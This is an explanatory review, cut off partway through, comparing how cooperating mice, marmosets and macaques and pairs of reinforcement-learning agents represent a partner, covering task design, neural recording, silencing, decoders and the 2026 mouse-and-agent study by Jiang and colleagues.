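# Do artificial agents learn to cooperate as animal brains do? Comparing their internal representations with neural recordings

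## What would it mean for an artificial agent's cooperation to mirror an animal brain?

A few research groups have recently compared cooperation in animals and artificial agents by giving both versions of the same task. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) placed two mice on opposite sides of a transparent divider and gave them water only if both poked their noses into their ports at nearly the same moment. They also trained pairs of small neural networks, which are programs made of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Each network steered an agent around a simulated grid, and the pair earned a reward only if both agents reached their targets within two time steps of each other.

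The aim was to find out whether "similar computational principles govern cooperation" in mice and artificial agents. The phrase is ambiguous, because a network could behave like the mice but work differently inside. If the two share only a task, their resemblance mostly reflects that task. Experimenters can read and alter every unit in a network, so if it shares a structure with the brain, they could use it in place of a brain for experiments that can't be done on animals.

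### Cooperation without sacrifice

Both versions require mutualistic cooperation, which is coordinated action that rewards both partners at once and never just one of them. The word "cooperation" often has a broader meaning. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a paper on cooperating bacteria, starts from the biologist W. D. Hamilton's classification of social behaviour by its effects on the lifetime reproductive success of the actor and the recipient. Mutual benefit helps both, altruism helps the recipient but harms the actor, selfishness does the reverse, and spite harms both. Laboratory experiments use these labels somewhat loosely, because the reward is water in a half-hour session rather than lifetime reproductive success.

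Mutualistic cooperation also differs from a social dilemma, in which individuals have to trade their own benefit against that of others. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* gives the example of a donation to charity. In the prisoners' dilemma, the best-known formal case, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. The mice have no such incentive to betray, because a mouse that pokes alone gets no water. Their difficulty is finding out where the other mouse is and timing their own action to match. Evidence from such a task therefore bears on how a brain or a network keeps track of a partner, but very little on generosity or the willingness to make sacrifices.

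### How an artificial agent learns the task

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, without showing it the right action. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this for several agents in an environment they share, so that each agent's surroundings include other agents whose behaviour shifts as they learn. Time runs in discrete steps. At every step an agent in the set-up of Jiang and colleagues receives an observation, a list of numbers giving the coordinates of both agents, both poke targets and the agent's own water port. A recurrent network of 256 units combines this observation, xₜ, with its own previous activity, hₜ₋₁, to produce its new activity, the hidden state:

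hₜ = ReLU(U xₜ + W hₜ₋₁ + b)

Training adjusts the numbers in U, W and b, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The term W hₜ₋₁ makes the network recurrent by carrying information forward from earlier steps. The hidden state can therefore reflect whether the partner is approaching or moving away, which a single set of coordinates does not show.

The agent computes two outputs from its hidden state. The policy output gives the probabilities of five actions (up, down, left, right, stay put), from which the agent samples its next move. The value output is a single number that estimates the reward still to come. The agents earn 4 points for each coordinated poke followed by a drink, lose half a point for each poke outside the time window, and lose a tenth of a point for each step in which they do anything else. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm, makes an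 action more probable if the reward that followed it exceeded the value estimate, and less probable otherwise. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

The two agents have separate networks, and neither is rewarded specifically for tracking its partner. The observation already includes the partner's coordinates, so it is unsurprising that the hidden state contains some information about them. Training determines how much of that information remains, how it is represented, and what effect it has.

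### Recording and silencing neurons

No instrument can record a mouse brain as completely as a programmer can read an artificial network. In calcium imaging, experimenters use a modified virus to give neurons the gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. Calcium rises inside a neuron when it fires, so the glow indicates activity. The experimenters implant a lens one millimetre wide above the region of interest and fix a miniature microscope to the animal's head. The mouse experiment recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a frontal area involved in tracking outcomes and the actions of others. The microscope films only the cells within the lens's field of view, at 30 frames a second, while the animal moves about. Software turns the film into one brightness trace per neuron, for an average of about 375 neurons per mouse. The glow outlasts the electrical impulses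 behind it, so analyses that need precise timing first estimate when those impulses occurred.

Recording shows which neurons are active when, but cannot show whether the behaviour depends on them. To test this, experimenters silence neurons, again using genes delivered by a virus. In the drug method, the gene produces a receptor, hM4Di, which quiets the neuron when the drug clozapine-N-oxide is present. An injection half an hour before the test reduces activity in the region throughout the session. In the light method, the gene produces a channel in the cell membrane, stGtACR2, which shuts the neuron down under blue light from an implanted optical fibre. Experimenters can then silence neurons for a single second, just before or just after a poke. Control animals carry only a fluorescent marker and receive the same drug or light, to check for side effects of the treatment itself.

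The counterpart in an artificial network is ablation, in which the experimenter sets the activity of chosen units to zero and runs the task again. The experimenter can choose these units by what they encode, whereas the drug and the light, used in this way, act on neurons throughout the targeted area regardless of what they encode.

### Representations, decoders and shuffle controls

In the broadest sense, a representation is a pattern of activity that varies systematically with something, such as a partner's position. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes this sense from two narrower ones. In the broad sense, activity only has to carry information, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires information relevant to the system's goals, in a format the rest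 of the system could readily use. The strictest sense requires that the system actually uses it.

A decoder tests whether activity contains the information in a usable format. The experimenter collects many examples of activity paired with, say, the partner's position, and fits a simple statistical model to predict the position from the activity. The model is then scored on examples left out of the fitting. For a two-way distinction, such as partner near or partner far, the model may be a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the two sets of patterns. Researchers usually call a decoder a probe when they apply it to an artificial network. They keep the model simple because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a complicated enough decoder would let one say that the retina represents the identity of objects, although the brain needs many further stages of processing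 to work that out.

A decoder can also score well by chance, because neural activity and an animal's position both change slowly, and two slow signals often line up even when they are unrelated. A shuffle control measures how often this happens. One common version shifts the neural recording by a random interval relative to the behaviour, moves the part that runs past the end to the beginning, and repeats the analysis hundreds of times with different shifts. This preserves how each signal changes over time but breaks their true alignment. The decoder's real score counts as evidence only if it is higher than nearly all the scores from the shifted data.

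Partners who coordinate well tend to approach their targets together, so a neuron whose activity depends only on the mouse's own position will also appear to encode its partner's. In this report, "partner representation" therefore means activity that carries information about the partner beyond what the individual's own state provides.

### Five things "mirrors" can assert

A mouse or an agent that has reached its own target should wait while its partner is far from the partner's target and act once the partner is close. For this single variable, the partner's distance from its target, the claim that the network mirrors the brain can mean any of five things. Each goes further into the mechanism than the one above it in the table, and each needs its own method.

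| Claim | What it asserts about the partner's distance | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Mouse and agent both wait while the partner is far away and act when it is near | Comparison of their actions, with shuffled trials as the baseline |
| Same decodable information | A simple decoder can read the distance from the mouse's neurons and from the agent's units | Decoders and probes, with shuffle controls |
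| Same geometry | Distances that evoke similar activity patterns in the mouse also evoke similar patterns in the agent | Similarity scores, which put a number on how alike two sets of patterns are under the same conditions |
| Same dynamics | As the partner moves or drops out of view, activity passes from one pattern to the next by the same rule | Models of change over time, fitted to both systems |
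| Same causal role | Altering the activity that carries the distance changes waiting and acting in the same way in both | Targeted silencing, stimulation or ablation |

Researchers also call a model brain-like because its units emit spikes as neurons do, or because it learns from experience as animals do. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) lists several such senses. These similarities are in the model's design or training, whereas the claims in the table are about what the trained network does.

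Two mice could each poke a fixed time after drinking, ignoring the other, and their pokes would often coincide. Shuffling one animal's trials against the other's exposes this strategy, because pure timing would do as well on the shuffled trials as on the real ones. But systems that do solve the same problem can still differ internally. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "solution degeneracy" for similar performance with strikingly different internal solutions. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) produced such differences deliberately by penalising each new network to the extent that its activity linearly predicted that of an earlier one. The new networks still learned their tasks, but held some of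 the relevant information in forms that are harder to decode linearly.

**From information to geometry.** Two codes can carry the same information but differ in geometry, meaning the full set of separations between their activity patterns. Suppose the partner's distance d runs from 0 to 8 steps. In code A, one unit's activity equals d. Code B has the same unit plus another, whose activity is 10 when d is 2 or less and 0 otherwise. A decoder that reads the first unit recovers d perfectly from either code. In code A, the patterns for d = 2 and d = 3 are 1 apart, as are those for 3 and 4. In code B, the patterns for 2 and 3 are √(1² + 10²), or about 10, apart, so the code divides near from far sharply. Comparing geometries does not require pairing particular neurons with particular units. If two geometries match fully, linear decodability matches too, because the separations determine how well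 a linear decoder can split the conditions into any two groups.

**From geometry to dynamics.** The geometry of activity patterns leaves out the rule that determines how one pattern leads to the next. For example, a mouse's activity and an agent's could move along the same line as a partner approaches. If the partner then disappears behind a screen, the mouse's activity might preserve the last known distance, while the agent's returns to a resting level because it needs fresh input to sustain it. As long as the partner stayed visible, the two would look the same. In *Beyond Geometry* (2023), Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues used three networks that had different internal rules but, with carefully tuned inputs, produced indistinguishable average trajectories.

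Their standard for "the same dynamics" is topological conjugacy. Let f move the first system forward by one step and g the second. The systems are conjugate if some continuous and reversible translation φ between their states satisfies

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

Translating a state and then advancing it in time gives the same result as advancing it first and then translating it. The translation may stretch and bend the activity, so two systems can have the same dynamics but different geometry. The five claims are therefore not strictly nested, and a match on one cannot replace a test of another.

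**From dynamics to causal role.** An agent's activity can match the mouse's in geometry and dynamics without affecting what the agent does. The agent's policy output depends on weighted sums of its hidden state. Suppose the weights cancel out along the direction in which activity varies with the partner's distance, and the recurrent connections never pass that variation on to directions that do affect the output. A probe would then decode the distance perfectly, even though the agent's decision to wait depended on something else. The size of an activity pattern also doesn't show how much it affects the output. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that when a recurrent network solves a memory task with as little total activity as possible, the patterns that account for most of the variation are not the ones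 that affect the output most. A comparison that gives the largest patterns the most weight could therefore report a close match between two systems based on patterns that have little effect on what either does.

To establish the fifth claim, an experimenter would have to change only the activity that encodes the partner's distance and see the same change in behaviour in both systems. For example, if the experimenter imposes the pattern for "partner far away" while the partner stands ready at its port, the mouse and the agent should both wait. Silencing a whole brain region is a much less specific test. It can show that cooperation needs something the region does, but a region that tracks the partner probably does much else too.

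## What do animal brains represent while animals cooperate?

Neuroscientists have recorded neural activity in mice, marmosets and macaques during tasks where an animal has to take account of others. Most of these studies were not designed for comparison with artificial agents, but their results show what an agent would have to match. Most of the recordings come from the inner surface of the frontal lobe, which includes the ACC and mPFC. Anatomists do not fully agree on how the frontal cortex of mice maps onto that of monkeys, so "mPFC" in a mouse study and a monkey study may refer to regions that do not correspond.

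### Where the partner is

*Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of mice trained to forage together. The mice earned a reward only when both went to the same reward zone, so each had to take account of where the other was heading. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow, and these roles remained stable. Nature published the work on 19 August 2026 as *Asymmetric prefrontal representations for leader–follower dynamics*.

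Calcium imaging showed that mPFC activity depended on the partner's egocentric position, meaning where it was relative to the recorded animal ("close by, on my left") rather than the arena ("in the north corner"). The researchers call this a social value map because the activity reflects how much the partner's position is worth to the animal. Leaders and followers had different maps.

Egocentric coding of another animal also occurs outside the mPFC. *Multiplexed representation of others in the hippocampal CA1 subfield of female mice* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from part of the hippocampus, a region best known for neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Most of the cells represented the other mouse's position relative to the animal's own, both during free behaviour and in a task where mice learned to follow another mouse for a reward. In a behavioural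 experiment reported in a conference poster, *Dissecting the Neurocognitive Architecture of Joint Action*, two cooperating mice still coordinated in an egocentric frame after researchers swapped their positions.

In macaques, the ACC uses both frames. In *Multicentric tracking of multiple agents by anterior cingulate cortex during pursuit*, Yoo, Tu and Hayden (2021) had two monkeys use a joystick to steer a circle around a screen. The monkeys earned juice for catching fleeing prey, and on a quarter of trials they also had to avoid a predator. The researchers modelled the firing of 167 neurons in the upper (dorsal) part of the ACC, adding a variable to a neuron's model only if it improved predictions on data not used for fitting. This helps separate responses to the monkey's own position from responses to its prey's position as the two positions converge.

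About two thirds of the neurons responded to the monkey's own position on the screen, and about the same share responded to the prey's. Of the 150 neurons with enough predator trials, 59% responded to the predator's position and 22% to all three. These groups overlapped more than chance would predict, so the monkeys did not have a separate set of neurons for other agents. A single neuron tended to have opposed maps for different agents, often firing less when the prey entered a place where it fired more for the monkey's circle. Neurons also tracked the distance and angle between the monkey's circle and the prey.

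The prey and predators in this game were computer programs, and the game involved no cooperation. The ACC also carries information about the partner in Jiang and colleagues' nose-poking mice, but Yoo and colleagues' result shows that a brain can track several agents at once without any joint reward. Partner tracking in a trained agent would therefore be weak evidence of anything specific to cooperation.

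The frame of reference also matters when comparing brains with agents. If a linear decoder can recover the partner's coordinates p and the animal's own coordinates s, it can also recover p − s, because subtraction is linear. Relative position could therefore be decoded both from a network that stores positions on the map and from a brain that stores the offset between two animals, even if the geometries of their representations differ. A frame that turns with the animal's head adds a rotation that a linear decoder generally can't undo.

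### What the partner is about to do

Where a reward depends on timing, an animal also needs to know when its partner will act. *Visuo-frontal interactions during social learning in freely moving macaques* (Franch, Yellapantula et al., 2024) studied two pairs of monkeys, with a clear divider between partners. Each monkey had a button, and when both held their buttons down at the same time, a tray of food pellets moved to each animal. Over 17 or 18 sessions, the share of pushing that partners did at the same time rose from about 60% to between 80% and 90%. Performance fell when the experimenters put in an opaque divider.

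The researchers recorded from only the subordinate monkey of each pair, so they could not test whether activity in two brains varies together. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) examined that question in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. The electrode arrays covered V4, a visual area that processes fairly complex features, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on the outer side of the frontal lobe. They picked up an average of 136 signals per session in one recorded monkey and 150 in the other, each from a single neuron or a small cluster. A wireless eye tracker recorded what the subordinate monkey looked at.

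About 70% of dlPFC cells fired more around each animal's push, beginning a second before it. Most responded to both animals' pushes. The firing before the partner's push could be a prediction of that action, but the monkey was usually watching its partner and may have seen it reach for the button. V4 cells responded mainly to what the monkey was looking at, and only 28% changed their firing around a push.

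Learning made it easier to decode information that was useful for the task. A decoder became better at telling from either V4 or dlPFC whether the monkey was looking at its partner or at the food, with an average improvement of 328%. That figure must refer to accuracy above chance, since raw accuracy starting at 50% could at most double. A rise from 5 to 21 percentage points above chance would be about this large. Decoding of two non-social objects, such as the monkey's own button and a spot on the floor, did not improve. The choice to cooperate became easier to decode from dlPFC but not from V4.

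Shi, Meisner and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical decision computations underlie behavioral and neural signatures of cooperation in primates*, give a more explicit account of how a brain might turn the sight of a partner into an action. Their marmosets, which moved about freely, had to pull two levers in synchrony. The researchers recorded from the dmPFC and modelled the decision to pull as drift-diffusion, a standard account of simple perceptual choices. In a simplified form, a running total x changes at each moment by

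xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + gₜ v + noise

and the animal pulls when x reaches a threshold. Here v is the strength of the evidence, which in this model comes from the variability of the partner's actions. The term gₜ is 1 while the animal looks at its partner and 0 otherwise, so evidence builds up only through gaze. Suppose the threshold is 10, x starts at 2 and looking adds 4 per second. Ignoring noise, the marmoset pulls after two seconds of looking. If earlier outcomes have raised the starting point to 4, it pulls after a second and a half.

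The firing of single neurons matched parts of this model. It ramped up before a pull, and the slope of the ramp corresponded to the rate at which evidence accumulated. Firing before the ramp depended on earlier outcomes and corresponded to the model's starting point. These findings concern how activity changes over time as well as what information it carries, so a modeller can look in a recurrent network for activity that climbs while evidence about the partner arrives and holds steady when the evidence stops.

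The model may not describe every cooperating pair. In *Diverse and Flexible Strategies Enable Successful Cooperation in Marmoset Dyads*, an earlier study of the same kind of task, Meisner, Shi and colleagues found that coordination suffered when the animals could not see each other or when an automated agent replaced the partner. But they also found strategies that did not depend on gaze. Animals of one species can evidently solve the same task in more than one way, as networks can.

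A brain may not use the same neural code to predict a partner's actions as it does to plan its own. *Neural activity in macaque medial frontal cortex represents others' choices* describes neurons that encoded the monkey's own choices differently from another's. A neuron can therefore respond to both kinds of choice but need a different decoder for each. An artificial agent whose units used one code for both its own next move and its partner's would differ from these neurons, even if it carried the same information.

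### Inferring value from behaviour

Experimenters can film an animal's position and actions, but they have to infer the value it places on a situation. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates that value by searching for a reward that would make the recorded behaviour likely. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward. When two animals interact, the estimate also has to account for what each expects the other to do.

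Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, set out one way to do this and applied it to trajectories from the mouse foraging task. They write the reward that animal i receives on arriving in state s as

rᵢ(s) = wᵢ · Φ(s)

The state includes both animals' positions, Φ(s) is a list of features of that state, and the weights wᵢ express how much animal i cares about each feature. The value of an action, Qᵢ(s, a), is the total reward the animal can expect after taking it. Later rewards count for less, and the calculation averages over the partner's likely moves. The method then assumes that animals choose better actions more often:

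P(a | s) ∝ exp(λ Qᵢ(s, a))

A large λ describes an animal that nearly always takes the best action, while λ = 0 describes one that acts at random. Fitting raises the scores of the actions the animal took relative to the alternatives, and keeps the values consistent with the rewards that follow.

The fitted model assigns a value to every moment of a session, including moments when the animal receives nothing. Researchers can then use these values as a decoder's target and test whether it can predict them from the activity of neurons recorded at the same time. Cheng and colleagues did this with their own multi-agent method and could decode the inferred values from mPFC activity.

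A later analysis by Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggests what the values might be. Across five pairs, the followers' inferred reward rose strongly when the partner was near, while the leaders' inferred reward depended much less on distance from the partner. The difference at short distances was statistically significant (p = 0.026), though five pairs is a small sample. In the pair shown in detail, the leader's reward depended mainly on its own location. Leaders may therefore have been heading for a place while followers headed for the leader.

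However, different combinations of rewards and expectations can explain the same path. A follower might stay near its partner because it values being close, or because it values the reward zone and expects the leader to go there. To separate preference from expectation, the researchers assumed that each animal correctly predicts what its partner tends to do, which may well be false for a mouse early in training. They also allowed the reward to depend only on the two positions and the distance between them, so the analysis could not have found a preference for anything else. In simulated games where they knew the true reward, the correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.83 when two agents had to cover two landmarks, but 0.34 for the blocking player in a competitive game.

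If value depends only on where the two animals are, it can be decoded from a brain area that encodes both positions, even if that area doesn't represent value itself. Comparing leaders with followers helps separate value from position, because the same arrangement of two mice can be worth different amounts to each. Activity that reflects value should therefore differ between the roles. Cheng and colleagues found role-specific maps, which fit this prediction, although leaders and followers may differ in other ways too.

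The experimenter's use of inverse reinforcement learning doesn't imply that the mouse performs it, though humans apparently can. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, participants learned about outcomes by watching the choices of agents whose preferences could differ from their own. Signals in the dmPFC represented the value of actions according to the observed agent's preferences. A mouse's egocentric map could be much simpler, representing how valuable the partner's position is to the mouse without any estimate of what the partner wants.

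### Role and identity

The mPFC of the foraging mice encoded the changing pattern of leading and following as well as the map of the partner. *Involvement of prelimbic cortex neurons and related circuits in the acquisition* reports that the prelimbic cortex, a part of the rodent mPFC, activates differently in leaders and followers among rats that cooperate for a shared reward. Before the cooperation experiment, most leaders had shown little anxiety, while most followers had shown intermediate levels. The neural difference between roles may therefore partly reflect temperament. Two artificial agents that start with the same architecture and reward have no prior difference in temperament, so any roles that emerge between them would need another explanation.

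Báez-Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Social agent identity cells in the prefrontal cortex of interacting groups*, studied macaques in groups of three, where a monkey has to keep track of which partner did what, as it does not in a pair. The monkeys sat around a rotating table and took turns choosing which of the other two would get food. Neurons in the dmPFC represented the other monkeys' identities, actions and outcomes, as well as the interactions between particular individuals. Because an offer does not reward both parties at once, this is reciprocity rather than mutualistic cooperation. Unlike the lever and button tasks, it requires a monkey to remember how the others have treated it.

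*Simultaneous oscillatory encoding of "hot" and "cold" information during social interactions* measured field potentials, the summed electrical activity of many neurons, in the macaque mPFC. These signals varied with whether the monkey was acting or observing, but not with which human it was interacting with. The researchers point out that Báez-Mendoza and colleagues recorded from a different site, used a different task, and studied monkeys interacting with other monkeys. Summed activity could also hide an identity signal if individual neurons preferred different partners and their responses cancelled out.

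### What happens when experimenters disrupt the activity

Two of these lines of work include a causal test. When Cheng and colleagues disrupted mPFC activity in the foraging mice, they cooperated less well, especially if the disruption was in the follower. The mice also changed how they weighed cues about themselves and their partners. This change is more informative than a drop in performance alone, because sluggishness or distraction would not obviously cause it. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Researchers map neurons in the brain involved with social interactions with others* (2021) reports that the macaques in the groups became less likely to reciprocate when experimenters disrupted the normal activity of the dmPFC neurons.

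The marmoset evidence is still correlational. Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist who did not take part in the study, said in The Transmitter's *Cooperating marmosets extend decision-making model of the brain* that stimulating or inhibiting the dmPFC during the task would show whether it drives the decision or only reflects it. The results from the macaque ACC, V4 and dlPFC are also correlational, since they come from recording activity alongside behaviour.

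This gap matters because frontal areas can encode a task without being necessary for it. *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions* (Sajid, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos, 2026) found that the mouse mPFC encoded some features of a task in which the animals acted to avoid a threat, but that the mice did not need mPFC activity to learn or perform the avoidance. The task involved no partner, so the finding doesn't contradict the foraging result.

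### Is there a cooperation code to mirror?

The variables that appear in the recordings follow the demands of each task fairly closely.

| Variable | Where it appeared | Why the task makes it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Others' position | Mouse mPFC (Cheng and colleagues); macaque ACC (Yoo and colleagues) | Reward depends on where the others are |
| Others' actions | Macaque dlPFC (Franch and colleagues); marmoset dmPFC (Shi and colleagues) | Reward depends on acting together |
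| Value of the partner's position | Mouse mPFC (Cheng and colleagues) | Some arrangements of the pair are closer to a reward than others |
| Role | Mouse mPFC (Cheng and colleagues) | One animal sets the direction and the other responds |
| Identity | Macaque dmPFC (Báez-Mendoza and colleagues) | Several possible partners have behaved differently in the past |

In all five studies, animal brains represent information about others, but its content and format vary. None of the variables is specific to cooperation. A predator's position matters to a fleeing animal, and drift-diffusion models describe decisions about flickering dots as well as decisions about partners. Timothy Hanks, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who commented on the marmoset work in The Transmitter, took the result as a sign that the computation is general.

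Sacheli, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *An evolutionary conserved neural mechanism for interpersonal coordination in primates*, compared humans and macaques and concluded that evolution had preserved a shared mechanism for coordinating movements with others. Even if they are right, a mechanism for joint movement in primates would not explain how a macaque remembers which group member fed it, or why a leading mouse and a following mouse have different maps.

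Differences between regions are also hard to interpret. V4 and dlPFC differed in the button task, but Scientific American describes recordings from freely behaving macaques in which a visual and a prefrontal area showed very similar activity, which varied in both areas with the animal's behaviour and social context. The five main studies differ in species, region and task all at once, so a difference between any two of them can't be attributed to one of these factors alone.

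This evidence suggests that animal brains represent several variables about a partner during cooperation, rather than a single cooperation code. A claim that an agent resembles a brain therefore has to name the variable, the brain region and the task. For a pair of agents that must reach their targets together, the most relevant animal findings concern the partner's position and readiness to act. An agent with only one possible partner has no use for that partner's identity, so failing to find identity in its representations would be little evidence about whether it resembles a brain.

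## What did the comparison of cooperating mice and artificial agents find?

Jiang and colleagues found that mice and artificial agents both learned to wait for a partner, and that the mice's ACC neurons and the agents' units both carried information about where the partner was. They ran similar analyses on the two systems and compared the trends, but did not measure how closely the activity patterns in one matched those in the other. Their evidence for a shared structure is therefore less direct than their conclusions suggest.

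### How the mice learned to coordinate

Each mouse first learned on its own to poke its nose into a port and then collect water at the opposite end of the chamber. Pairs then trained side by side in 30 daily half-hour sessions. The two mice had to poke within 3 seconds of each other in the first 5 sessions, 1.5 seconds in the next 10, and 0.75 seconds in the last 15. A sound marked each success until the final stage.

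A trial was correct if both mice poked within the window and a miss if only one did. Mice that poke often will sometimes both poke within the window by chance. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers kept one mouse's poke times unchanged, cut its partner's session into the stretches between correct pokes, and shuffled the order of those stretches 1,000 times. The cooperation index is the actual share of correct trials minus the share in the shuffled data.

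Of 38 pairs of mice, 76% finished above chance. Of those, 41% (12 pairs) beat chance by more than four standard deviations. The published learning curves for correct and missed trials come from these 12 pairs. Mice could therefore learn the task, but it was hard for them.

To test what the coordination depended on, the researchers gave ten trained pairs a solid, opaque divider for part of a session. The mice completed fewer trials correctly and missed more than in the periods before and after. The usual divider had holes near the poke ports, so the solid one also prevented touch and probably reduced smell. The result shows that the mice needed information about each other, but not that they needed to see each other.

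In a non-cooperation condition, each mouse got water for its own pokes whatever its neighbour did. Coordination stayed at chance, so working side by side was not enough to synchronise the mice. In a unilateral condition, the first mouse got water for every poke, while the second got it only when its poke coincided with the first's. The second mouse also did no better than chance, which the researchers take as evidence against simple copying. But the first mouse no longer had a reason to wait, which made it a less helpful partner for a mouse trying to follow it. The result fits the idea that both mice have to adjust to each other, but it doesn't rule out that copying contributes.

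Over training, the mice more often approached the partner's side of the chamber, waited, and interacted by bringing their noses together across the divider. A mouse was waiting if it stayed in the half of its compartment nearest the poke port for more than 1.5 seconds, without poking, until the partner arrived. Time spent interacting rose by 159%. At first the mice faced each other head-on, but later they stood at an angle of about 120° with both noses turned towards the ports, which let them keep in contact while getting ready to poke. Their movements were more synchronised just after these interactions than just before. With the opaque divider, waiting and interaction almost disappeared.

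### What the ACC neurons encoded

The recordings covered 12,798 neurons in 17 pairs of mice. Some neurons responded to correct pokes, others to misses, and a largely separate set to pokes behind the opaque divider. Decoders could distinguish the three kinds of poke from activity within 150 milliseconds of each one. Mice whose activity separated correct pokes from misses more clearly had a higher percentage of correct pokes, and this relationship accounted for about 23% of the variation between mice.

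This decoder may have been detecting the partner's presence rather than success. In some trials both mice seemed to poke, but one did not reach far enough in to trigger the sensor, so the equipment recorded a miss that the mice probably took for a success. The researchers sensibly left these trials out of the neural analysis, but that left only misses in which one mouse was away from its port.

They also looked for activity related to two decisions, called "hold" and "proceed". A mouse held if it arrived first, waited at least 1.5 seconds and then took part in a correct trial. It failed to hold if it poked while its partner was still away. A mouse proceeded if both mice arrived within half a second of each other and poked together. It failed to proceed if both were beside the ports and its partner poked but it did not. Correct decisions became more common with training.

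Decoders could distinguish holding from failing to hold, proceeding from failing to proceed, and holding from proceeding. They used neural activity from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds before the poke, which excludes the poke and its outcome. But they may have relied on differences in how the mouse was standing or moving beforehand, since a mouse waiting by a port moves differently from one walking up to it.

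Oesch, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Anterior cingulate neurons combine outcome monitoring of past decisions with ongoing movement*, recorded from the ACC of mice that worked alone, judging how fast a light was flashing. Movement features taken from video of the mice explained a relatively large share of the neural activity. The animals' previous choices and their outcomes explained a further share that movement could not.

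Jiang and colleagues did a partial check of this kind. With the opaque divider in place, they found moments when a mouse happened to move as it would when approaching, waiting or interacting. Neurons that responded to those behaviours in the normal task were not active at these moments, so they were probably not just responding to the movement. The main text describes no similar check for the hold and proceed decoders.

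The clearest evidence about the partner comes from neurons that track position. The researchers counted the neurons whose activity correlated with the recorded mouse's distance from its poke port, and those whose activity correlated with the partner's distance from its own port. With the opaque divider in place, the fraction of neurons that tracked the mouse's own position fell by 23%, while the fraction that tracked the partner's fell by 76%. Mice with more partner-tracking neurons also cooperated better, though the number of these neurons accounted for only about 18% of the variation in cooperation between mice. The number of neurons that tracked a mouse's own position did not correlate with how well it cooperated.

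Part of the 76% drop could occur because the opaque divider disrupts the mice's coordination. Suppose a neuron follows only the mouse's own position, with a correlation of 0.5, and the positions of the two mice correlate at 0.6. The neuron will then correlate at about 0.3 with the partner's position and may count as a partner neuron, although it doesn't encode the partner. If the divider reduces the correlation between the mice's positions to 0.1, the neuron's correlation with the partner's position drops to 0.05, and it would stop counting as a partner neuron.

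### How unique variance separates the partner from the self

To deal with this problem, the researchers calculated unique variance, the share of activity that one animal's movements explain after removing what the other's also explain. They later used the same method on the agents. It relies on partial least squares regression, which finds combinations of movements and combinations of neurons that vary together as strongly as possible. The calculation has five steps:

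1. Fit the regression to both mice's trajectories and the activity of all the recorded neurons. Let V be the share of the variation in neural activity that it explains.
2. Shift the partner's trajectory by a random interval, leave everything else in place, and fit again. Do this 1,000 times and call the average Vₚ.
3. Subtract to get the partner's unique variance, Uₚ = V − Vₚ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, shifting the mouse's own trajectory instead, to get Uₛ = V − Vₛ.
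5. Shift both trajectories to find V₀, the share explained by chance. The partner's fraction of the explained variance is then Uₚ / (V − V₀), and the mouse's own is Uₛ / (V − V₀).

In an example with invented numbers, the full regression explains 30% of the activity. It explains 27% with the partner's trajectory shifted, 12% with the mouse's own shifted, and 5%, the chance level, with both shifted. The partner's unique variance is therefore 3 percentage points and the mouse's own is 18. Of the 25 points above chance, the partner uniquely accounts for 12% and the mouse itself for 72%. The remaining 16% is activity that either trajectory could explain, so it is not assigned to either. If the partner's path were an exact copy of the mouse's own, the regression would explain just as much with the partner's path shifted, and the partner's unique variance would be about zero.

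In the ACC, the mouse's own position and its partner's position each explained unique variance in neural activity. When an opaque divider separated the mice, the variance explained by the partner's position fell substantially, while the variance explained by the mouse's own position changed little. The partner's position also explained more variance in the two seconds before a correct poke than while the mice were drinking, when neither needs to know where the other is. Within each pair, the better cooperator had the stronger partner signal, and mice with stronger signals waited more. Shared movement therefore cannot explain the whole result.

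The method removes only the neural activity that the mouse's own trajectory explains. If a mouse turns its head whenever its partner approaches, activity caused by the head turn will count as partner variance. The opaque divider can't fully rule this out, because hiding the partner also removes much of the behaviour directed at it. Oesch and colleagues used a similar subtraction but included head direction, body position and video of the animal's movements in the same model. Such a model would be a stricter test of partner representation, because posture is also part of the animal's own state.

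Random shifts can also produce false positives. In simulations reported in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, several common safeguards, including circular shifts, did so up to 100% of the time when unrelated signals drifted slowly. But such drift should produce spurious partner signals with either divider, so the large drop in these signals behind the opaque divider suggests that most of the signal in the normal task was real.

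### Silencing the ACC

The recordings could not show whether the mice needed this activity, so the researchers silenced ACC neurons in 18 pairs with the drug method. They tested each pair once on the drug and once on saline. On the drug, the mice had fewer correct trials, and their pokes in those trials were further apart in time. The numbers of misses and total pokes did not change significantly, so the mice had not lost interest in poking, but they spent less time approaching, waiting and interacting.

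General anxiety or a loss of interest in other mice could have caused this, so the researchers tested for both. Mice on the drug travelled as far as usual in an open arena and spent as much time in its centre, which anxious mice tend to avoid. They also preferred a stranger mouse to an empty cup as much as usual. The drug did not affect cooperation in control mice that lacked the receptor.

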